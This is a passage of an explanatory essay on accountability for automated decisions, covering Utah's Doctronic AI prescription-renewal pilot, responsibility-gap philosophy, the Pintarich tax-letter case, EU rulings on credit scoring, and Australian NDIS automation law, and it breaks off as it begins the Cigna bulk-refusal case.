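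Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. Doctronic's program checks a national database of prescriptions, then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes and whether she has noticed side effects. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills and antidepressants, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

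The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the program sends the renewal first, and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

The state later slowed the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it can move to the second phase.

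### What the reviewing doctors agreed with

In May, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one, when doctors still checked everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at these. Counting either doctor's approval, the figure rises to 97%. The program escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought this appropriate in 69% of them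 and overcautious in the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Program recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agrees | 655 |
| – only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| – neither agrees | 22 |
| Program escalates to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thinks this appropriate | 193 |
| – physician thinks this overcautious | 87 |

The 97% is a weaker result than it sounds, because the second opinion could only raise the program's score. No second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved, though a second physician might have questioned some of them. If doctors objected to 9% of renewals at random, two would object to the same renewal less than 1% of the time (0.09 × 0.09), so a program that renewed everything would score over 99%. In fact the second physician upheld about a third of the first one's objections,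 so the doctors were evidently noticing some of the same problems.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the doctor starts from the machine's answer, as with ECG reports. Doctronic's reviewers judged only what the program had collected, so they couldn't catch a symptom that its questions had missed. But doctors also disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disputed cases generally carried mild risks. About three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence yet that patients had benefited.

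### The licensing board's objection

Utah's doctors mostly learned of the pilot after it had started. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because whoever authorises it has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officials had in effect told the board "you don't have a say in it".

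The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials replied that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The pilot was therefore already operating at the ordinary standard of care. This is a good answer about phase one, but the board was worried about later phases. Phase one is meant to test whether the state can stop requiring the physician review that makes phase one safe. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this objection in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

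A policy memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gives a better reply by comparing the program with how renewals are ordinarily handled. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, so the signature that the program would replace is sometimes little more than a click. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The memorandum also describes the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, whereas the program has only a conversation and a list of past prescriptions. The program's patients also have long-term illnesses, for which a full medical record matters most.

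The board and the state disagree about what renewing a prescription involves. If it mainly means checking answers against a guideline, it resembles releasing laboratory results, which software already does. If each renewal is a fresh judgment that this patient should go on taking this drug, the hurried doctor is doing it badly, and a program that asks eight careful questions may do it better, though no one has judged the matter. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, took the board's side when he told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". His organisation's policy accepts that a developer can bear the liability for an autonomous program, but he evidently doesn't think liability supplies all three.

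### The name on the prescription

Doctronic advertises its malpractice insurance, which the company says explicitly covers the AI and is meant to hold it to a standard like a clinician's (Medical Economics, 2026). But its terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the state's memorandum of May 6. The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

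An insurance policy pays only what the company owes, so a cap on its liability makes the policy nearly worthless to patients. The cap also removes most of the incentive that the instrumental view relies on. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 seriously harms a patient, at a cost of $100,000. A company that pays in full loses an average of $10 per renewal, so it gains by spending up to that amount to prevent the harm. If its liability is capped at $200, its average loss is only two cents per renewal.

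The state proposed to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or buy coverage for the risks of AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't worked out who is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

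The insurance hasn't replaced the signature either. Every renewal goes to the pharmacy under the licence of a physician the company employs. If the later phases go ahead, this will include renewals that no physician has read. The state describes this doctor as the accountable practitioner behind the order. Yet in the 2025 agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the program "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the state can't easily present the doctor's licence as a guarantee if it has promised not to act against it.

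This signature is odd because the rules would allow Doctronic's physician to sign without looking in phase three, whereas a cardiologist who signs an ECG report that way has broken a rule. The physician would provide the authority to prescribe, the program would make the assessment and the insurer would provide the money. Somebody would also have to explain decisions, and the agreement makes some provision for that. The program logs each step of its decision, and the pharmacist learns that the renewal came from an AI and can contact one of the company's doctors directly with any doubts. The patient can ask for a human review at any point. However, the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not hear about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors, though it does update the national prescription database.

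### From renewals to new prescriptions

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and the state has said any extension would need a new decision. By then Utah had gone further with other companies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, provided reviewing physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early figures would have missed that target, although the drugs are different and the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

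Nolla Health has permission to start treatment as well as continue it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's app, which examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes creams for acne, unless the acne is severe. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot runs until October 2027. In early October, two further pilots had permission but had not begun: August AI would renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercises.

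Nolla's app both makes a finding (this is mild acne) and exercises a power (use this cream). The app makes the finding itself, but its makers have limited the power by letting it choose only from a set of treatments that doctors have approved in advance. Most of the discretion over treatment therefore lies with the people who drew up the set.

It is also unclear how far Utah can authorise this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Federal law may treat the app as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and may reserve prescribing for licensed humans.

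### When nobody is to blame

Suppose that the Doctronic pilot reaches phase three. A man asks to renew his blood thinner and mentions that his stools have been dark lately, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The program should send him to a doctor. It has done so in every test, but this time it attributes the dark stools to the iron tablets he also mentioned and renews the drug. He bleeds badly and spends a week in hospital. The insurer can pay his bills, but his family also want to know whose fault it was.

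The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what a machine does. We hold people responsible for a machine's actions if they could have known what it would do and could have controlled it. When a machine learns from experience, its behaviour no longer follows from rules anyone wrote, and neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. If that lack of control is nobody's fault, blaming either of them would be unfair. Matthias thought we must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

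Three years later, in *Killer Robots*, Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that armies should not use them, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, no one can fairly be held responsible. The programmer may have warned that it could make mistakes, the officer who sent it couldn't control which targets it selected, and the weapon can't be punished because it can't suffer.

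The same search fails in the case of the blood thinner, at least at first. The engineers tested the program thoroughly. The physician whose name is on the renewal never saw it, and the state had agreed that she didn't have to. The program has no money, licence or conscience. But Matthias's argument depends on how unpredictable the program is. The version of LumineticsCore in the 2018 trial was "locked", meaning it didn't learn from the patients it tested. Its maker couldn't predict which patients it would get wrong, but knew fairly well how many. A company that releases a program knowing it will miss 13% of cases has chosen to accept those misses, and can be asked to defend that choice. A conversational program that its owner keeps adjusting is harder to vouch for based on old tests.

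Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs and Alberto Giubilini, are sceptical about the gap. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice. We can demand an explanation, ask someone to put things right or change how much we trust them, even if nobody deserves punishment. The man's family could reasonably respond to Doctronic in all three ways.

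In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who fear such gaps to say more exactly when one arises and why it would matter. People already suffer harm for which nobody is to blame, from falling branches and from rare reactions to well-tested drugs. We regret these harms and sometimes compensate the victims, but we don't usually think the lack of anyone to blame is itself a moral problem. If programs harm fewer patients than hurried doctors do, using them seems better, even if more of the injuries that occur are nobody's fault.

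A believer in the gap can reply that a branch in the program doesn't decide anything. Somebody entrusted the man's treatment to the program, and he went to it for a decision about his own body. This reply has some force, but it supports a claim to an explanation, which someone can owe the man without being to blame. The company is the obvious candidate to owe him one.

### Can a company answer for a judgment?

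In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations hold views of their own, which can differ from the views of everyone in them. If they are right, a company could have reasons of its own and owe them to someone, as a person can. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. For example, a company might ask three ophthalmologists to review a positive eye test that a patient disputes. The ophthalmologists agree that the finding should stand only if the image is clear enough to read and shows haemorrhages.

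| | Is the image clear enough? | Does it show haemorrhages? | Should the finding stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's votes are consistent, but the majority votes contradict one another. If the company reported all three, it would be telling the patient that the image is clear, that it shows haemorrhages and that the finding is nevertheless wrong. A company that has to defend its conclusions can't report a contradiction. It might let the first two votes decide the third, and uphold the finding although two of its three experts reject it. The finding would then be the company's own, reached by its procedure and supported by reasons that most of the reviewers don't share.

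List and Pettit hold that such a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Digital Diagnostics and Doctronic seem to meet all three conditions when they decide to release a program. They have the error rates, can see what is at stake, and can switch the program off. If Doctronic released its program too early, the company is to blame for what happened to the man with the blood thinner, even if no single employee is. Holding companies responsible in this way closes a good part of Matthias's gap.

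It is harder to say whether the company meets the conditions for one patient's result. When LumineticsCore reports that a woman's retina shows no more than mild disease, nobody at Digital Diagnostics has seen her photographs. One could say that the company has nonetheless examined them, because the program is part of how it forms its views, just as the voting rule is part of how the committee forms its own. List and Pettit's account allows this, since it is concerned with how the whole organisation works and not with what it is made of. On that reading, the negative result is the company's judgment.

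The reading is plausible only if the company later answers for the result as an author would. Suppose the woman's sight gets worse and she asks why the test cleared her. If the company is merely liable, it will pass her letter to its insurer and may advise its staff to say nothing. An answerable company will have someone look at her photographs, tell her what they show, and withdraw the result if it was wrong, even if it owes her no money, for example because a specialist caught the disease in time. Liability can discourage a company from explaining, because every explanation may become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that promised only to pay could therefore end up less answerable than one that had promised nothing.

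Someone who holds the constitutive view may object that the employee who explains the result is looking at the photographs for the first time. Nobody had reasons for clearing the patient, so she is making a new judgment and using it to support the old result. But the objection would also count against many human institutions. When a hospital answers a complaint about a doctor who has since left, someone reads the notes and defends or corrects what the doctor wrote, and patients accept this as the hospital's answer. Those notes do record a doctor's reasons, while Doctronic's logs record the questions its program asked and the rules it applied, but an employee can at least endorse or reject these.

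A company that accepts liability may still lack the authority to make medical decisions. Utah insists that its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a regulated profession, which is why a physician's name has to appear on renewals that she may never read. The state is considering alternatives, and its slides for the licensing board list several "long-term regulatory hypotheses". One would treat programs somewhat like young doctors: the FDA would evaluate their training, the state would monitor them in a "digital residency", and the licensing division would provide continuing enforcement. The division could then suspend a program that prescribed badly, which would protect patients and cost the owner money. But the program couldn't explain itself at a hearing, so the division would have to summon someone from the company.

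## A tax letter and a credit score: what courts count as a decision

Nobody can be held responsible for a decision unless somebody or something has made one. Two courts have had to rule on whether that had happened, and at first their answers seem the wrong way round. Australian judges held that nobody had made a decision about a taxpayer's case, even though he had received a letter that read like a decision in his favour. In the European Union, judges held that a German company made a decision when it calculated a credit score, which it passed to lenders as information.

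### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich was late with his tax returns for 2010 to 2013. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 of it tax and $335,000 interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The law allows this if, for example, special circumstances make it fair and reasonable.

The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. The two men remembered the call differently, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". According to Celantano's notes, the office wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to show his bank.

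Celantano typed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates in the system. The computer produced the letter, which went out on December 8 under the printed name of a Deputy Commissioner, without Celantano having read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano later testified that he hadn't known the letter would contain the sentence about interest and couldn't explain how it got there.

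The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. The tax office kept sending him statements with a growing balance. When his accountant asked about this in February, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. It later told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest.

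Pintarich argued that the tax office could use its power to cancel this interest only once and had done so in December 2014, so its later decision was invalid. The first judge thought that the letter didn't deal with the old interest. All three appeal judges disagreed and held that, on the letter's natural reading, the payment would clear the whole debt. Although they accepted his reading of the letter, he lost the appeal by two votes to one.

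### No conclusion, no decision

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, but neither he nor anyone else with the authority to cancel the interest had reached a conclusion about it. He wrongly believed that he couldn't cancel it himself because a more senior officer had to approve anything above $75,000, which made it even less likely that he had made up his mind.

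The judges took their formula from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. Justice Finn held that the arguments came too late, because the member had already reached a conclusion and done something that made it final. Everyone in that case accepted that the member had made up his mind, but they disagreed about whether he had acted on it. Pintarich's case was different because there was clearly an act but no conclusion.

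In Austin's terms, the majority treated the letter as a misfire, like the purser's wedding. One could instead call it an abuse, like an insincere promise. The cardiologist who signs an ECG report without looking is a similar case, since her signature still confirms the finding. But she means to confirm it, whatever it is, whereas Celantano didn't mean to rule on the interest at all, which supports the majority. But he did mean to send an official letter about the debt in whatever words the template supplied.

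The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might now be less able to rely on official letters. They thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter didn't reflect a real conclusion. This is only partly reassuring, because the best evidence of what an official was thinking comes from the official. LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax office could now argue in other disputes that a mental process had gone wrong. A senior tax officer admitted the outcome was "a bad look", a remark that gave the journal article *'It is a bad look'* its title. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

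Pintarich might have done better arguing that the letter was part of a contract, or relying on estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. The judges raised both possibilities at the hearing, and he tried to add them to his case. The court refused because the tax office might have brought other evidence if he had raised them at the trial. The case therefore doesn't establish that an agency can always disown its letters.

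### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have ruled for Pintarich. He thought the court should consider whether Celantano had acted within the tax office's normal practices, and whether "the world at large" would understand the result as a decision. The office had assigned the request to Celantano, he had the authority to grant it, and he had caused a letter to go out that appeared to do so. Kerr compared this with an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. A court's order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, though there are procedures for correcting it.

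Standing still matters on this view. If a dog catcher sends you a tax demand, Kerr said, you can safely ignore it.

Kerr also distinguished between whether a decision exists and whether it is valid. A court can set aside an official decision that rests on a serious legal mistake, and sometimes the agency may treat it as void without going to court. The tax office could have argued that the letter was such a decision, but chose not to. Officials need a way to undo the error when a computer cancels a million-dollar debt because of a misplaced decimal point. That need might favour the majority's rule, but Kerr's distinction largely meets it. His approach would require the office to identify a legal defect in the letter, whereas the majority's rule only requires it to prove that its officer did not have that decision in mind.

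Pintarich had also shown the letter to his bank, as people pass on what a reliable person has told them and expect that person to stand behind it. Kerr pointed out that if the letter counted for nothing, the bank might have lent money it otherwise would not have.

In the best-known part of the dissent, Kerr wrote that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with humans involved only if someone sought a review, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The article *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a similarly flexible, modern interpretation. But the computer in this case was doing little more than a mail merge, and Kerr's argument about the unread letter doesn't depend on the existence of programs that can weigh evidence.

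### Programs with legal power to decide

The court did not hold that computers can't make decisions. Nobody had given a program the power to cancel Pintarich's interest, and nobody claimed that a program had done so. The majority accepted that their formula might not suit every legal question. They discussed a council that received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one, it refused the other, even if no official had thought about refusing it.

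Parliament can also give a program the necessary authority. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decisions count as those of a government agency. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, report that Australian statutes contained 46 such provisions by 2024. These provisions fit Searle's formula, since the program's output counts as the agency's decision because the statute makes it count. Federal drafting advice in OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) treats this express authority as required whenever a system itself makes an administrative decision.

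Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a benefit decision may come from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer needn't have considered any claim.

Legislators have been more cautious about automating discretionary decisions. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if another law permits them and the decisions involve no discretion or judgment. Ordering people to isolate after a positive COVID test roughly fits that second condition, whereas detaining someone in a psychiatric hospital requires judgment.

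Australia went further on August 19, 2026, when Parliament passed a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the head of the agency running the scheme may arrange for programs to take actions that involve a discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The last phrase is remarkable after Pintarich's case. Members of Parliament can give a program's output the legal effect that an official's state of mind would have had, without believing that a program can form one.

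The memorandum also describes safeguards. The chief executive must make each arrangement in writing, can't delegate that power, and may replace a program's result with a better one. Before a program handles anything that calls for judgment, the chief executive must publish a procedure that it should always follow, and must be satisfied that the relevant circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. If the law requires notice of an action, the notice must disclose that a program took it. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes a July amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The final changes in the Senate, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future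 Generations)* (2026), included none on automation.

Under the published procedure, the chief executive in effect exercises the discretion once, for everybody, instead of case by case, much as the German municipality decided in advance what to charge speeding drivers. That suits a fine better than an assessment of how much help a disabled person needs. OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025) warns that Senate committees look for programs that would inflexibly apply predetermined criteria where each case deserves a decision on its merits. A procedure for how a program should "always" judge something seems open to that objection.

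Brennan and her colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney believe that no earlier Australian law expressly allowed automated discretion so broadly. They also doubt that the people affected will find anyone to answer for the results. Only the chief executive may replace a program's decision, so staff who notice a mistake can't use that power to correct it, and the chief executive doesn't have to consider a request to do so. They fear that people could also lose their right to an internal review, because the chief executive can't review his or her own decisions. According to the memorandum, however, rights to review on the merits stay as they were. With one person responsible, people will know whom to blame, but the chief executive will know no more about most of these cases than Doctronic's physician would about the prescriptions issued under her name.

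Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. In 2023, the commission that investigated Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, recommended that the government consider one. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026), but bills without government support seldom pass.

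MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026) notes that a narrower duty takes effect on December 10, 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the duty also covers programs that only substantially shape such decisions, so an organisation can't avoid it merely by having an employee take the last step.

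An employee's last step can matter a great deal elsewhere in Australian law. Under plans the government announced in 2025, trained assessors would interview NDIS participants and enter their answers into a tool called I-CAN, which would generate a support plan and a budget. The assessors could request a new assessment with different inputs, but couldn't change the result. A spokesperson for the agency said that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because people would conduct the assessments. Brennan and her colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. They also point out that the government's consultation papers treat the assessment as an input to the decision to approve a plan, not as a decision that people can challenge separately. A tribunal could then order another assessment but couldn't change the plan.

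### A score that is a decision

A German credit agency relied on much the same distinction between an input and a decision. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends lenders the result as a score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing business secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

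OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA. OQ then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards do not give people a right to have a human make the first decision.

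In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges divided the rule into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, but its preamble mentions measures that significantly affect people, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
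2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that a program had produced the score.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases if the score is too low.

It followed that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

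The judges also argued that treating the score as a mere preparatory step would leave the applicant without an explanation from anybody. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would have to explain the logic behind it, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency does know, but wouldn't have to tell her because, by its own account, it had decided nothing. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling didn't make SCHUFA's scores unlawful. According to Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German law authorised them.

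Much depends on the words "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and that the EU court settled the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. A high rate of refusals doesn't prove that description right. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of those 97 after looking only at their incomes and debts, the score may have changed just two results. A better test would be to look at applicants with low scores but good incomes and few debts. If the bank refuses nearly all of them too, the score is determining its decisions.

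The agency may not know this. Its legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores, and the same score could be a decision at one bank and information at another. That is odd if a decision is something an author makes, but less odd if the law's purpose is to protect the person affected.

The court's reasoning could apply to medicine too. A LumineticsCore result has a significant effect on patients whether it sends them to a specialist or home for a year, even if nobody has diagnosed them. In the EU, a clinic might have to treat that result as an automated decision and meet Article 22's stricter conditions for health data.

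### Ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling established who owes people an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. The same court addressed that second question on February 27, 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested that she couldn't afford it. The agency resisted giving her the details, citing trade secrets.

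The judges held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency had to explain them concisely and in a form she could understand. Handing over a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough. The judges suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far changes in their data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

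The court also rejected a rule of Austrian law that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. An agency that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's.

Such an explanation lets the customer dispute a mistake and have it corrected, for example if she has lived at the address for five years. But if the data are right, she has learned only which fact counted against her, and may still want to know why people who moved recently should be denied a phone contract. Someone has to justify that policy, and a fuller description of the program won't do that. The ruling therefore secures part of what answerability requires. The right to contest the decision is supposed to secure the rest, but it can do so only if the person who hears her objection can change the result.

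### New rules in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. European regulators have read "necessary" more strictly, so this change would help online lenders. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal. It keeps the right to human intervention and leaves the word "decision" undefined, so the reasoning in the SCHUFA case could still apply.

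Borrowers have gained a separate right under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, she can demand an explanation, give her own view and ask for a review. This applies even if the processing was only part of the assessment, so she doesn't have to prove that no person considered her application.

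Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, so it is uncertain whether a credit score counts as a decision in Britain.

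Under the British rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Like the majority in Pintarich's case, a British court may therefore have to find out whether an official really considered the matter. In Australia, the lack of human thought meant that there was no decision and Pintarich got nothing, whereas in Britain it means that the decision is automated and the person affected gets extra protection. Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that an employee was involved, and courts will have to judge how much involvement is enough when, for example, doctors sign insurance refusals in bulk.

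### Thought, appearance and effect

The majority in Pintarich's case looked for a mental process, and the European judges looked at practical effect. Kerr's test lies somewhere between the two, since it depends on how an authorised official's act would appear to others. The three tests give different results:

| | Did someone with authority reach a conclusion? | Would people take it for an authorised decision? | Does it largely settle the outcome? |
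|---|---|---|---|
| The letter to Pintarich | No | Yes | It did for his bank, until the tax office went back on it |
| A low SCHUFA score | Not at SCHUFA | No, it looks like information | Usually |
| A program's refusal of a benefit, under a statute that lets programs decide | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| An officer privately makes up her mind to cancel the interest, but does nothing about it | Yes | No | No |

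None of the judges would have called the last case a decision, because the majority also required an overt act.

The mental process test fits the constitutive view, on which a judgment needs an author. The test can protect people: if the template had produced a refusal that nobody had read, Pintarich could have insisted that his request was still waiting for an answer. Australian law lets people challenge an official's failure to decide, so an agency can still be taken to court when no official has considered a request. But the test is of little use to someone who has already relied on a favourable letter. It also rewards carelessness, because an officer who had read the letter before sending it would have found it much harder to deny having made the decision.

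The practical effect test fits the instrumental view better because it gives duties to whoever controls the result. It also stops the agency and the lender from each sending the applicant to the other. But it can't supply reasons that nobody had. No one at SCHUFA had concluded that OQ wouldn't repay a loan, so an employee who explained her score would have to reconstruct how a program reached it and then decide whether to defend the result.

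A country could consistently adopt both courts' rules, because the courts used the word "decision" for different purposes. The Australian judges needed to know whether the tax office had used up a legal power. The European judges needed to know whether a company owed someone protection, and they never suggested that SCHUFA had the power to grant or refuse the applicant a loan. Under both rules, if the tax office sent a letter that no official had read, it would have to explain itself and correct its mistake, but the letter wouldn't cancel any interest. That would have done little for Pintarich, who already had an explanation and wanted the office to keep its word.

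## Insurance refusals signed by doctors in bulk

In 2023, journalists reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were refusing claims that a program sent them without looking at the patients' records. These doctors did mean to refuse the claims, unlike the tax officer whose computer produced Joseph Pintarich's letter, who never meant to rule on his interest.

### Sixty thousand refusals in a month

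Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In 2021 a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the refusal letter. ProPublica, which investigated the case with The Capitol Forum, found that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

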